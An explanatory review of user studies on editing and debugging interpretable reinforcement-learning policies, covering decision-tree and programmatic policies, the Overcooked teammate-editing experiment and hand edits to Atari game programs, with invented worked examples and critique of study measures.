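# User studies of editing and debugging interpretable reinforcement-learning policies

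## What editing a policy means and what has to be measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, for example a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Designers choose the reward so that high totals go with the behaviour they want. Training then searches for a good policy, which is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to every situation $s$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return

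$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. (Many algorithms also count later rewards slightly less than early ones.)

Many reinforcement-learning policies are neural networks, which consist of numerical weights rather than rules a person could change. This makes them hard to debug, as *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) points out. Some researchers therefore train policies as decision trees or short programs, partly in the hope that users will be able to change them. In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot whose owner goes on a diet. They say that changing the relevant part of the policy in the robot's settings would be faster than waiting for the robot to learn the new habit. The claim is plausible,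 but their experiments compared two algorithms for growing trees in a simulated navigation task, and nobody edited a tree. Testing the claim requires user studies that measure what happens when people try to change a policy.

### Policies a person can read

A tree policy chooses an action through a series of yes/no tests. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) defines each test as a comparison between one feature of the situation and a threshold. The answer decides which branch comes next, and the path ends at a leaf, which names the action. An editor can therefore change the feature or threshold in a test, change the action at a leaf, or add or remove whole branches.

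Here is an invented tree policy for a cart that carries parcels around a warehouse. The cart senses the distance to the nearest obstacle, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel.

1. If an obstacle is less than half a metre ahead, turn left.
2. Otherwise, if the battery is below 10%, drive to the charger.
3. Otherwise, if the cart is carrying a parcel, drive to the front desk.
4. Otherwise, drive to the shelves for the next parcel.

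Suppose an episode is a one-hour shift, and the reward is +10 for each delivered parcel and −5 for each collision. A shift with three deliveries and two collisions has a return of 20, and so does a shift with two deliveries and no collisions, but a warehouse manager probably wouldn't consider them equivalent.

A programmatic policy is written as readable code, which can also contain loops or arithmetic. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved similarly. *Learning to Synthesize Programs* instead produced programs for a simple grid world from reward alone. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 88 works on interpretable policies and finds that decision trees are still the most common form.

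In 34 of those 88 works the readable policy is a surrogate for another model. The usual way to get one is distillation, which means fitting a simple policy to imitate a trained neural network. The method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, goes like this:

- Run the trained network and record each situation together with the action it chose.
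- Fit a decision tree to those records.
- Run the tree itself, so that it gets into the situations its own mistakes lead to, and label those situations with the network's actions.
- Add the new records to the old ones and fit again, drawing a situation more often if a bad action there would cost a lot of future reward.
- After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weighting in the fourth step concentrates a small tree's few tests where they matter. Editing the distilled tree doesn't change the network, so the edit affects the robot only if the tree is what runs it. The edit is lost if someone later retrains the network and distils it again.

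A policy in tree form can still be hard to read. Bastani and colleagues report trees of under 1,000 nodes that play a simplified version of Pong perfectly. Trees of that size are small enough for a program to check their safety properties, which was the purpose of the work, but large for a person to edit by hand. Roth and colleagues recall chess experts who struggled to follow a program that explained itself fully through a very complex tree. Small trees can also perform worse. Silva and colleagues trained trees with gradual tests and then converted them to plain yes/no tests. The average return fell only from 500 to 499.5 on a pole-balancing task, but from 97.9 to −88 on a simulated lunar landing. Anyone editing the converted lunar-landing tree would therefore start with a much worse policy than the original model.

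### Three edits and their alternatives

Suppose the cart sometimes runs out of power in the far aisle because a 10% charge is not enough for the trip back. Raising the threshold in rule 2 to 25% is a bug fix, because the goal stays the same and the policy was failing to meet it. The alternative is to retrain the policy with more episodes that begin in the far aisle.

Now suppose the warehouse wants its parcels at the loading dock. The editor replaces "front desk" with "loading dock" in rule 3. This edit reflects a new goal rather than a fault in the old policy. Without access to the rules, the designers would move the +10 reward to the dock and train again.

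The last edit adds the constraint that the cart must stop whenever a person is within two metres. The editor writes a new test for this and puts it above rule 1. If the test came second, a cart with an obstacle ahead would turn left even with a person within two metres.

Instead of writing the constraint, a supervisor can stop the cart each time it gets too close to someone, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to fit these corrections. *MILE* (2025) tried this with ten people, who could take over from a robot's policy at any moment, and used their interventions to fine-tune the policy. Another option is to add a penalty to the reward. But if a close pass loses 5 points and a delivery gains 10, the policy with the highest return may well include some close passes, whereas the rule at the top of the tree applies every time the sensor detects a person.

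If "person nearby" is not among the policy's inputs, an editor cannot express the constraint by rearranging the tree. Actions are limited in a similar way. An editor can send the cart to the charger more often, but cannot make it dock properly if it never learned how.

### Finding the fault, making the change, checking the result

Debugging a policy takes three steps, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. The editor has to find the fault (the rule or missing rule that causes the bad behaviour), change the policy, and check whether the new policy is better, including in situations unrelated to the original complaint.

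Reading a policy can be enough to find a fault. Silva and colleagues trained drones to follow simulated wildfires that always spread from southeast to northwest, and the resulting tree ignores the actions for flying south and east. A reader can guess how the drones would handle a fire that spread the other way. Often, however, the bad behaviour shows up many steps after the decision that caused it. For example, a cart may run out of power in the far aisle because it set out for the shelves at 12% charge, when nothing yet looked wrong.

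*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports an experiment that separated diagnosing a fault, changing the policy and checking the result, although the editors were copies of the language model Claude Opus and the policy was a robot's neural network. Seven editors each received one failing task. The only editor that succeeded was working on a robot that let go of a cube too early. It replayed 16 of these early releases with a differently worded instruction, and the robot held on in all 16, so the fault lay in how the policy responded to the wording. The editor then changed 1,024 numbers in the network, with a condition that limited the change to similar states. An operator checked every submission on 64 test cases that no editor had seen. Two other edits made no difference beyond noise, and four editors returned the policy unchanged. In a later attempt at a stacking task, an edit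 removed the wrong decision it targeted, but the task still failed because the robot lacked the skill of placing the object.

The check matters just as much when the user never edits a rule. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent's moves on a small game board, and the system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. In the group that received every update automatically, the new policy did better in 74% of comparisons on the board where the person had given the corrections. Averaged over 18 boards, the figure was 65%, so testing only on the familiar board would have overstated how often the updates helped.

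### Predicting a policy is not changing it

Studies of interpretable policies often ask people to predict what a policy will do. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for the pole-balancing task (a decision tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network) and asked them to predict what each would do in five situations, but not to edit any of them. Participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable.

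To predict what a policy will do, a person follows one path from a given situation to an action. To edit the policy, they must start from the behaviour they want and work out which change to the rules would produce it. They also need to know which other situations pass through the same rule. In reinforcement learning, an action also affects what the agent meets next, so a new threshold in rule 2 changes where the cart will be ten minutes later. A person could predict every move of the cart correctly without knowing whether 25% is a better threshold than 15%.

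Two experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest the gap is real. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a small model were better at predicting its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments. This difference nearly vanished in a later experiment when the screen pointed out what was unusual, so the likely cause is that the display showed too much information.

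*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying editing. Its 43 participants worked with models that classified incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read a tree that explained the model, another could rewrite the tree by hand, and a third could rewrite it with automatic help. Across the tasks, the hand editors predicted their model's output correctly 80.6–92.8% of the time, compared with 60.5–77.1% for the readers. But on the data used for the original model, the hand-edited models were right in only 59.8% of cases, compared with 78.9% for the unedited ones. The hand editors already knew the rules they had written, and the two groups were predicting different models, so the editors' better predictions don't show that their models were better.

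The drop in accuracy could mean either that participants damaged the model or that they moved it to a new goal, depending on which data the model was meant for. The researchers had given participants background rules drawn from a different part of the data. On that part, the hand-edited models scored 71.4% against 49.5%, although the overall effect of the group was not statistically significant.

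### How one score can mislead

In the cart example, again with invented numbers, an episode is a success if the cart delivers every parcel on time. The original policy succeeds in 70 of 100 test episodes. Someone then raises the battery threshold from 10% to 25% and reruns the same 100 episodes.

| Invented example | Success after the edit | Failure after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before the edit | 60 | 10 | 70 |
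| Failure before the edit | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The edit raised the success rate from 70% to 85%. It repaired 25 of the 30 failures but broke 10 episodes that used to go well, perhaps because a cart with 20% charge now turns away from the front desk with a parcel on board. Those 10 are side effects, meaning behaviour that was right before the edit and is wrong after it. A more careful edit that repaired 15 failures and broke nothing would also score 85%, so the success rate can't distinguish between the two. The difference may not matter much if the new failures are late parcels, but it matters a great deal if some of them are collisions with people.

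To count side effects, a study has to run the old and new policies from the same starting conditions and compare them episode by episode, repeating the runs several times if chance affects the outcome. It also has to judge both policies against the current goal, so after the move to the loading dock, a parcel that no longer arrives at the front desk does not count as a side effect.

If the editor tried 15%, 20% and 25% on these same 100 episodes and kept whichever scored best, the 85% is biased upward. A held-out test avoids this bias by using situations the editor did not see while editing.

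### What to ask of each study

A reader of any policy-editing study first needs to know who made the edit, because a researcher who designed the rule language knows where to look, unlike a stranger recruited online for half an hour. The researcher's success proves that a suitable edit exists, but not that a user would find it.

What a good result shows depends on what the edited policy is compared with. An improvement over the unedited policy shows that the edit helped. Showing that editing was the better way to improve the policy requires a comparison with retraining, changing the reward or giving corrections. The choice of measure needs the same scrutiny, because return, success rate, side effects, correct predictions and user ratings can give conflicting results for the same edit.

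Time is the easiest of these to leave out. Chen and colleagues did record it. People editing by hand spent 7.18 minutes on average, and people with automatic help spent 3.36. For the household robot of Roth and colleagues, a fair comparison would time both editing and relearning. The editing time would include finding the rule, changing it and checking the result. The relearning time would include the relearning itself and any time the owner or someone else spends writing a new reward or correcting the robot's mistakes.

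## People editing an AI teammate's decision tree in Overcooked

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to directly testing whether people can improve a learned policy by changing its rules. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a decision tree as a player's partner in the cooking game Overcooked, then let participants edit the tree between rounds. They compared these participants with people whose partner never changed, people whose partner went through extra training, and people who played with a neural network.

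The game is Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks have 200 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they collect ingredients, cook them in a pot, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. The players share one score. Paleja and colleagues changed the game so that the players move simultaneously, because a program could otherwise raise the team's score just by acting faster than a person can.

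The experiment used two kitchens:

- In *Forced Coordination*, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass items to each other. Each soup earns 60 points.
- In *Optional Collaboration*, each cook can work alone or share ingredients with the other. A soup with both onions and tomatoes earns 50 points, and a soup with one ingredient earns 30.

In both kitchens the team also gets a few points for useful steps along the way, such as putting an ingredient in a pot.

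A case study with neural-network partners from an earlier project shows why a player might want to edit a partner. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a human player tried to walk less by passing ingredients over the central counter. The network had not learned to work this way and stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the player instead copied the network's habit of carrying ingredients around the ring, the team scored 40. The researchers had to play repeatedly to work out that habit, and the player could not change it.

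### From gradual tests to a readable tree

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the expected reward. Yes/no tests don't suit this method. A slight shift in a threshold usually leaves every answer the same, so the algorithm can't tell which direction is better. A differentiable decision tree solves the problem by making each test gradual during training. The output of test $i$ is

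$$y_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,(\vec{w}_i^{\,T}\vec{x}-b_i)\right)}.$$

Here $\vec{x}$ is the list of features that describe the situation, $\vec{w}_i$ gives each feature a weight, $b_i$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the output changes around the threshold. The output is between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 when the weighted sum of the features equals the threshold.

Suppose an invented test has two features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. "A soup is ready" has weight 4, and "the human is holding an onion" has weight 0.5. The threshold is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1. If a soup is ready and the human has no onion, the output is 0.88. If the human has an onion but no soup is ready, it is 0.18. A small change to any weight changes these outputs slightly, so the learning algorithm can compute which way to adjust each weight.

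A tree of such tests is difficult to read, because each test can mix all the features and none gives a definite answer. Paleja and colleagues therefore simplify each test by keeping only the feature with the largest weight and turning the output into a yes or no. The invented test becomes "Is a soup ready?"

Rounding the output would normally bring back the original problem with small adjustments, but the straight-through trick avoids this. The tree uses the rounded answer to choose an action, while the algorithm calculates its adjustments as if the answer were still gradual. The tree therefore plays with yes/no tests throughout training. Silva and colleagues converted their trees to yes/no tests only after training, and lost most of the performance on the lunar-landing task. Editing the tree in the cooking game changes the partner itself, because the tree is not a distilled copy of a network.

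The tree's inputs are 13 yes/no features describing what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and what is on the counters. Its actions are whole tasks, such as "get an onion" or "place the held ingredient on the counter", and a path-planning program works out the individual steps. This keeps the tree small and lets people edit it in everyday terms, but they can use only the features and tasks that the designers provided.

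Each leaf holds a set of probabilities instead of a single action. For example, a leaf might give "get an onion" a probability of 80% and "get a dish" 20%, and the partner picks between them at random with those probabilities each time it reaches the leaf. During training, a penalty discourages leaves from spreading their probability over many actions. Paleja and colleagues also tried trees with one fixed action per leaf, which would be easier for users to understand, but these did not perform as well.

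### Pruning 256 leaves to two or three

Large trees learned better than small ones. The researchers tried sizes from 8 to 256 leaves and chose 256, which means 255 tests. They then shrank the trained tree with a method they call contextual pruning. It removes only those parts of the tree that can never affect an action:

1. Record the range of values each feature can take. In this game every feature lies between 0 and 1.
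2. Go through the tests from the top of the tree downwards. At each one, compare the threshold with the values that are still possible at that point.
3. If the threshold is outside the possible range, the answer is always the same, so mark the test for removal.
4. Narrow the range for the branches below. For example, once a test has established that a soup is ready, a second test for the same thing further down is redundant.
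5. Remove the marked tests and the branches that no situation can reach.

The pruned tree behaves exactly like the original. It had two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration, so the partner's whole policy was one yes/no test in the first kitchen and two in the second.

In a large tree, such as those of Bastani and colleagues, a person would have to search for the faulty rule, while a tree with one test leaves almost nothing to search. Participants could change the few existing rules, but a more sophisticated strategy required new ones. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people can build on a very simple policy than of whether they can debug a complicated one.

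### The editor and the five groups

Participants edited the current tree in a graphical interface, with no time limit. They could add or remove tests, change the feature in a test, change the actions at a leaf and adjust their probabilities. The tree could grow to a depth of four, which allows up to 16 leaves and 15 tests. The editor did not simulate the new policy or check it for contradictions, so participants found out whether an edit worked by playing the next round. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding simulation and contradiction checks in the future.

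The researchers recruited 50 people and randomly assigned ten to each of five groups:

- The **editing group** could change the tree after each round.
- The **retraining group** waited while an algorithm trained the tree for five more minutes after each round, then saw the result.
- The **visible-tree group** saw the tree after each round, but the tree never changed.
- The **hidden-tree group** played with the same unchanging tree and never saw it.
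- The **network group** played with an unchanging neural network.

Participants first practised the controls with a partner that moved at random. They then played four rounds in each kitchen, with the kitchens in random order. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the last round. The editing group therefore had three chances to edit the tree before that round, and their first round shows how they did with the original tree. The whole session took 71 minutes on average.

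Because four of the groups started with the same tree, comparing the editing group with the visible-tree group can show whether being able to edit the policy helped, and comparing the visible-tree group with the hidden-tree group can show whether seeing it helped.

### The network's head start

Before the experiment, Paleja and colleagues ran each policy through 50 simulated games with the artificial partner it had trained with. They also hand-coded two pairs of simple programs for Optional Collaboration. In one pair, each cook worked alone, and in the other, the cooks shared ingredients.

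| Average score in simulation | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written programs, cooks working alone | not applicable | 306 |
| Hand-written programs, cooks sharing ingredients | not applicable | 408 |

The editing group therefore started with a much weaker partner than the network group. In Optional Collaboration, the tree scored less than half as much as the hand-written programs that shared ingredients. Those programs show what two well-coordinated cooks can score, but a tree of depth four might not be able to do equally well with a human.

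The network was also trained with Fictitious Co-Play, a method that prepares an agent for unfamiliar people by having it practise with many artificial partners. It had 96 partners, made up of three versions of each of 32 models, from the beginning, middle and best stage of their training. The tree learned alongside just one partner, so if the network group scores higher, the reason could be the variety of training partners rather than any disadvantage of trees. The researchers point out that the difference in starting strength makes the comparison between readable and unreadable policies harder to interpret.

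The network was not an ideal teammate either. In Optional Collaboration, it scored 295 in simulation, close to the 306 scored by the cooks who worked alone, and the researchers observed that it mostly acted independently. They suspect this is because about a third of its training partners behaved completely at random, so it learned not to rely on a partner.

### Best score and last score

The main analysis by Paleja and colleagues used each person's best score from four rounds in a kitchen. A second analysis used only their score in the last round, which participants had been trying to maximise.

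Comparing best scores instead of last scores can change who comes out ahead. In an invented example, an editor scores 170, 260, 150 and 180, while someone with an unchanging partner scores 190, 200, 195 and 205. The editor has the higher best score (260 against 205) but the lower last score (180 against 205). Editing makes a partner vary from round to round, and more variation tends to raise the best of four scores. The best score is still useful because a real user could save the version that worked well and return to it. But one high score could also be luck, especially when the tree's leaves choose actions at random.

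The table shows which comparisons were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination, best score | Forced Coordination, last round | Optional Collaboration, best score | Optional Collaboration, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and visible tree | no difference | no difference | editing higher | editing higher |
| Editing and hidden tree | no difference | no difference | editing higher | no difference |
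| Editing and retraining | no difference | no difference | editing higher | no difference |
| Network and editing | network higher | network higher | no difference | no difference |
| Network and retraining | network higher | no difference | network higher | network higher |
| Network and both unedited trees | network higher | network higher | network higher | network higher |

"No difference" means that the researchers reported no significant difference. With only ten people per group, a real difference could easily go undetected.

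### Forced Coordination: no overall gain from editing

In Forced Coordination, the editing group did not do significantly better than the groups with an unedited tree. The network group had higher best scores than the other four groups. In the last round, it also beat the editing, visible-tree and hidden-tree groups, but its lead over the retraining group was not quite significant (p = 0.0275, threshold 0.025). No group improved significantly from the first round to the last.

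Although the editing group as a whole did not benefit, several people in it scored higher in the third and fourth rounds than anyone in the network group. This suggests that at least some people could use the editor to create a very good partner.

The editing group's average score fell after the first round and rose towards the end. Paleja and colleagues compare this to Bruce Tuckman's 1965 model of human teams, whose performance often dips while members get used to each other and recovers once they agree on how to work. A simpler explanation is that early edits made the tree worse and later edits partly fixed it. Neither the fall nor the recovery led to a significant overall change, so four rounds are too few to choose between these explanations. The researchers recommend running more rounds to see whether the rise would continue.

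The kitchen layout may also have made mistakes more damaging. The cooks depend on each other for every soup, so a partner that no longer passes the right item can keep the team from making any. In Optional Collaboration, by contrast, a player whose partner has become less helpful can still cook alone.

### Optional Collaboration: a gain from a weak start

Editing looked much better in Optional Collaboration. The editing group's best scores were significantly higher than those of the retraining, visible-tree and hidden-tree groups (p < 0.05 for each). The network group also beat these three groups, but its scores did not differ significantly from the editing group's, even though the editing group had started with a far weaker partner.

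The last round gives weaker evidence that editing helps. The editing group scored significantly higher than the visible-tree group, but the researchers report no significant advantage over the hidden-tree group or the retraining group. The visible-tree and hidden-tree groups had identical partners, so a reliable benefit of editing should appear in both comparisons.

Changes over time are consistent with the best scores. The editing and retraining groups both improved significantly from the first round to the last (p < 0.01 for each), while the three groups with unchanging partners showed no significant improvement. Practice at the game is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. This is not conclusive, because two groups can differ in whether their change is significant without differing reliably in how much they changed.

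The results may have differed between the kitchens because the original tree had more room for improvement in Optional Collaboration. It scored only 171 there, while two cooks working separately could reach 306, so even a basic extra rule might have helped a lot. In Forced Coordination, it already scored 315. Even in Optional Collaboration, no group came near the 408 points of the hand-written programs that shared ingredients.

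Paleja and colleagues report scores and ratings but do not describe the edits, so readers can't tell whether the successful editors corrected an existing rule, added new ones or only changed the probabilities. The researchers also did not count side effects of the edits, which a higher team score could hide.

There was also no held-out test, since each edited tree played only with the person who had edited it, in the kitchen where that person had practised. This is a reasonable test for a personal assistant, where the owner's preferences are what matter, but it doesn't show whether the edited partner would work better with anyone else. Players may also have adapted to the partner while editing it, and the team score combines the two effects.

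### Editing against five minutes of retraining

Of the five groups, the retraining group offers the most direct comparison between changing a policy by hand and letting an algorithm change it. After each round, the algorithm went through these steps:

1. It used the person's recent play to adjust a model that imitates human players.
2. It trained the tree for five minutes with this simulated human as its partner.
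3. It tested the new tree with the simulated human and went back to the previous tree if the new one was worse.
4. It showed the participant the resulting tree before the next round.

The only significant difference in score between the editing and retraining groups was in Optional Collaboration, where the editing group's best scores were higher. The groups' last-round scores in that kitchen did not differ significantly, and neither did their best or last-round scores in Forced Coordination.

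Participants' opinions more clearly favoured editing, though again only in Optional Collaboration. The editing group rated the teamwork as more fluent than the retraining group did (p < 0.01) and viewed the partner more positively (p < 0.05). People may have liked having control, or just having a partner that scored well. Paleja and colleagues found that higher-scoring partners generally received better ratings.

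The two methods did not compete on equal terms:

| | Editing by hand | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each change | no limit | five minutes |
| Source of information | the person's own experience and plans | a model of the person based on recent play |
| Check before the next round | none beyond the person's own judgement | simulated games |
| If the change makes the policy worse | the person has to notice and repair it | the algorithm restores the old policy if the simulation shows a decline |

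Each five-minute retraining session was less than 1% as long as the original training, which took about 12 hours per policy on a desktop computer. The researchers chose the limit to keep the experiment practical and acknowledge that such a short session might not improve the policy. When it didn't, participants played the next round with the same tree as before. The researchers do not say how often this happened, so it is unclear how much retraining the group actually experienced.

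The safeguard gave retraining an advantage, but a new tree could do well with the simulated human and still suit the real person badly. The editing group had no safeguard. If the editor had included a quick simulation of each new policy, participants might have caught some bad edits before playing with them.

The comparison is also incomplete because the researchers do not report how long people spent editing, though they note that sessions lasted longer when participants had to understand and change a policy. Someone who spent 15 minutes on an edit would have had three times as long as the algorithm, and would also have done all the work themselves.

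Editing by hand gave better peak results than a very short retraining session in only one of the two kitchens. The experiment did not compare editing with overnight retraining, or with training the tree from the start with a wide range of partners. The network group's results give some idea of what longer and more varied training can achieve, but that group used a different kind of policy. None of the groups could change the reward.

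### Seeing the tree without changing it

Neither the visible-tree group nor the hidden-tree group could change their partner's rules, and the visible-tree group did not score significantly higher in either kitchen. One reason may be that a policy with one or two tests is easy to work out from watching it play.

An earlier pair of experiments in Minecraft had a similar outcome. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023) describes a robot helper that collected materials while a person built a house. The researchers designed its decision trees by hand, and participants could look at the trees but not edit them.

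In one experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about the robot. People who saw its decision tree understood its choices and predicted its actions better than people who saw no explanation. In the other experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built the house alone. Novices finished faster when a short phrase described what the robot was doing, but not when they saw the full tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without. Paleja suggests that reading the explanations took more of their attention than it was worth.

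In Minecraft, the tree was on screen during play and could have distracted participants. In Overcooked, participants looked at the tree between rounds, so distraction is a less likely reason for the lack of benefit. Both results fit the distinction between predicting a policy and improving it. With a tree, the Minecraft participants predicted the robot better but did not build faster.

Participants in the Minecraft experiment nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent when they could see its tree. From ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that the tree helped.

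### Who benefited from the editor

In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees scored higher in the last round and improved more from the first round to the last. This does not show that they were better editors, because the last-round analysis included all five groups, and 20 of the 50 participants never saw a tree. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect something else, such as an engineering education or experience with logical puzzles. To show that familiarity helps with editing in particular, the researchers would have to find a stronger effect in the editing group than in the others, and they do not report such a comparison.

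Experience with video games made no significant difference to last-round scores. Writing about the same 50-person experiment in an earlier thesis, Paleja reported that extroverted people, experienced gamers and people who knew decision trees were all better at creating strong teammates. Of these traits, only familiarity with trees remains significant in the 2024 paper. With so few participants and many traits to compare, such findings can easily change with the method of analysis.

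Opinions of the editor varied widely. Its average usability score was 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some people scored it above 75, which Paleja and colleagues count as good, and others scored it below 35, which they count as poor. Some participants may therefore have struggled with operating the editor rather than with deciding what the partner should do. The researchers suggest that people might find it easier to change a policy using plain language than using a tree editor.

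The participants were also unusually well suited to this kind of tool. They were aged 18 to 32, all had some university education, and most of the students were in engineering. They worked with tiny trees, familiar kitchen objects and a game that gave them a score within minutes. Paleja and colleagues expect more complex tasks to need larger trees and more time to understand them. The owner of a household robot might have less technical background, face a much larger policy, and wait days to find out whether an edit had worked.

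## Atari programs edited by their own authors

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes three changes to programs that play Atari video games. It prints two of the programs in full, so a reader can see which rules changed and what else those rules might affect. In the Overcooked experiment, ten people changed a partner's decision tree, but the researchers did not describe any of the edits. The Atari researchers made all the edits themselves, so their results show what changes the programs allow but not what users can do.

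### From a neural network to Python code

The INTERPRETER method distils a trained neural network into a decision tree. It uses much the same routine as Bastani and colleagues' method, with ten rounds of 10,000 steps of play each.

The tree doesn't see the picture on the screen. A separate tool called OCAtari reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, so the inputs are numbers such as the height of the ball. Each test in the tree then takes one of two forms:

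$$x_i \le c \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_i - x_j \le c,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two features and $c$ is a threshold. Most decision trees use only the first form. The second lets a single test compare two objects, for example to find out whether the ball is above the paddle. A tree that looks at one feature at a time can only approximate this comparison with many tests, such as whether the ball is above the middle of the screen while the paddle is below it, and so on for other heights. In the Atari games, trees restricted to single features did not come close to the networks' scores, even when the trees were large.

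The drawback of comparing features is the number of possible tests. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER therefore discards features that never change, such as the position of a fixed ladder in another game. This leaves 54 features in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the algorithm ran out of memory on the games with the most features.

Finally, INTERPRETER turns the tests into Python if-else statements and merges branches that lead to the same action. Programs with 64 nodes (including both tests and leaves) matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. In those six games, an editor starts with a competent policy, unlike someone editing Silva and colleagues' converted lunar-landing tree.

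Code that reproduces a simple rule perfectly can still be awkward to change. Kohler and colleagues also distilled an expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which gives 27 units of nitrogen after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. The program makes exactly the same decisions, but it doesn't contain the numbers 45 and 80. One of its tests subtracts the days since planting from a nitrogen figure and compares the result with −17.5.

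If that figure is the total nitrogen applied so far, as seems likely from the numbers, the test triggers both later doses. On day 45 the result is 27 − 45 = −18, and on day 80 it is 62 − 80 = −18. If a farmer lowers the threshold by seven to delay the second dose by a week, the third dose is also delayed by a week. The researchers did not edit this program, but it shows how an edit can have a side effect even in code of only a few lines.

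### Seaquest: one rule for rescuing divers

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the manual, the aim is to rescue as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards the agent for killing enemies but not for saving each diver it has picked up. Both the network and the distilled program learned to fight but did not bring divers back to the surface.

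The researchers added a rule at the top of a 32-node program so that the agent goes up if there is a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

This is a large effect for such a small edit, but the measure counts an agent that saves one diver and then sinks the same as one that saves twenty. Kohler and colleagues do not report the total game score, the number of divers saved or how long the submarine survived.

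In the printed program, the new rule comes first, so no other rule applies while its condition is true. In the original program, 11 of the 13 lines that choose an action make the submarine fire as it moves. The new rule makes it go straight up without firing or dodging, even with a shark in the way. The agent might therefore kill fewer enemies and lose lives sooner.

Fewer kills would not count as a side effect, because the edit replaces the goal the reward encouraged with the one in the manual. Losing the submarine earlier would be a fault under either goal, because it ends the chance to rescue more divers.

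An outsider might also have struggled to write the rule, which checks whether the horizontal position of an object called "diver_0" is greater than zero. An editor has to know whether the name refers to a diver in the water or one already on board, and what value the position takes when there is no diver. The researchers knew the tool that supplies these features, and Delfosse had helped develop it.

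Other parts of the Seaquest program would be harder to edit. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between features remain easy to understand because they represent, for example, the distance between two objects along one axis. This is true of some tests, such as one that compares the horizontal positions of the player and a shark. But another test subtracts an enemy submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. The result may help the program imitate the network, but it isn't a distance, and the effect of changing the test's threshold is hard to predict. The successful edit avoided this problem by adding a rule above the learned ones without changing them.

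### Pong: watching the wrong object

Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which two paddles hit a ball across the screen. The game controls the enemy paddle, which follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two are usually at almost the same height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a 99.6% correlation between the two heights while an agent played at random. A policy can therefore play well by watching the enemy paddle instead of the ball, and this mistake never shows in the normal game.

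Delfosse and colleagues discovered this fault by reading a decision tree. Their agents, called SCoBots, turn the screen into a list of objects, then calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds. Reinforcement learning trains a small neural network to choose actions from these relations, and a method from Bastani and colleagues distils the network into a tree. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one moment in Pong, they saw that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the tree made little use of information about the ball.

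To check this, they tested the agents in a version called *NoEnemy*, in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Scores fell to the level of random play, both for the SCoBots and for ordinary neural networks trained on the screen image. A common way of inspecting such networks is to highlight the parts of the screen that influence an action. This method had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but it could not show that the network was using the enemy paddle as a substitute for the ball.

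The much smaller Pong program that Kohler and colleagues later distilled has the same weakness. Only one of its six if-statements uses the enemy paddle. When the ball is towards the enemy's side of the screen, that statement compares the enemy's rescaled height with 0.25 and moves the player's paddle down or up depending on the result. The researchers replaced the enemy's height with the ball's height and changed nothing else.

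The editors could probably keep the threshold of 0.25 because the ball and the enemy paddle are nearly always at the same height, which is also why the fault arose. If the right feature had behaved differently from the wrong one, they would also have needed a new threshold and perhaps different actions.

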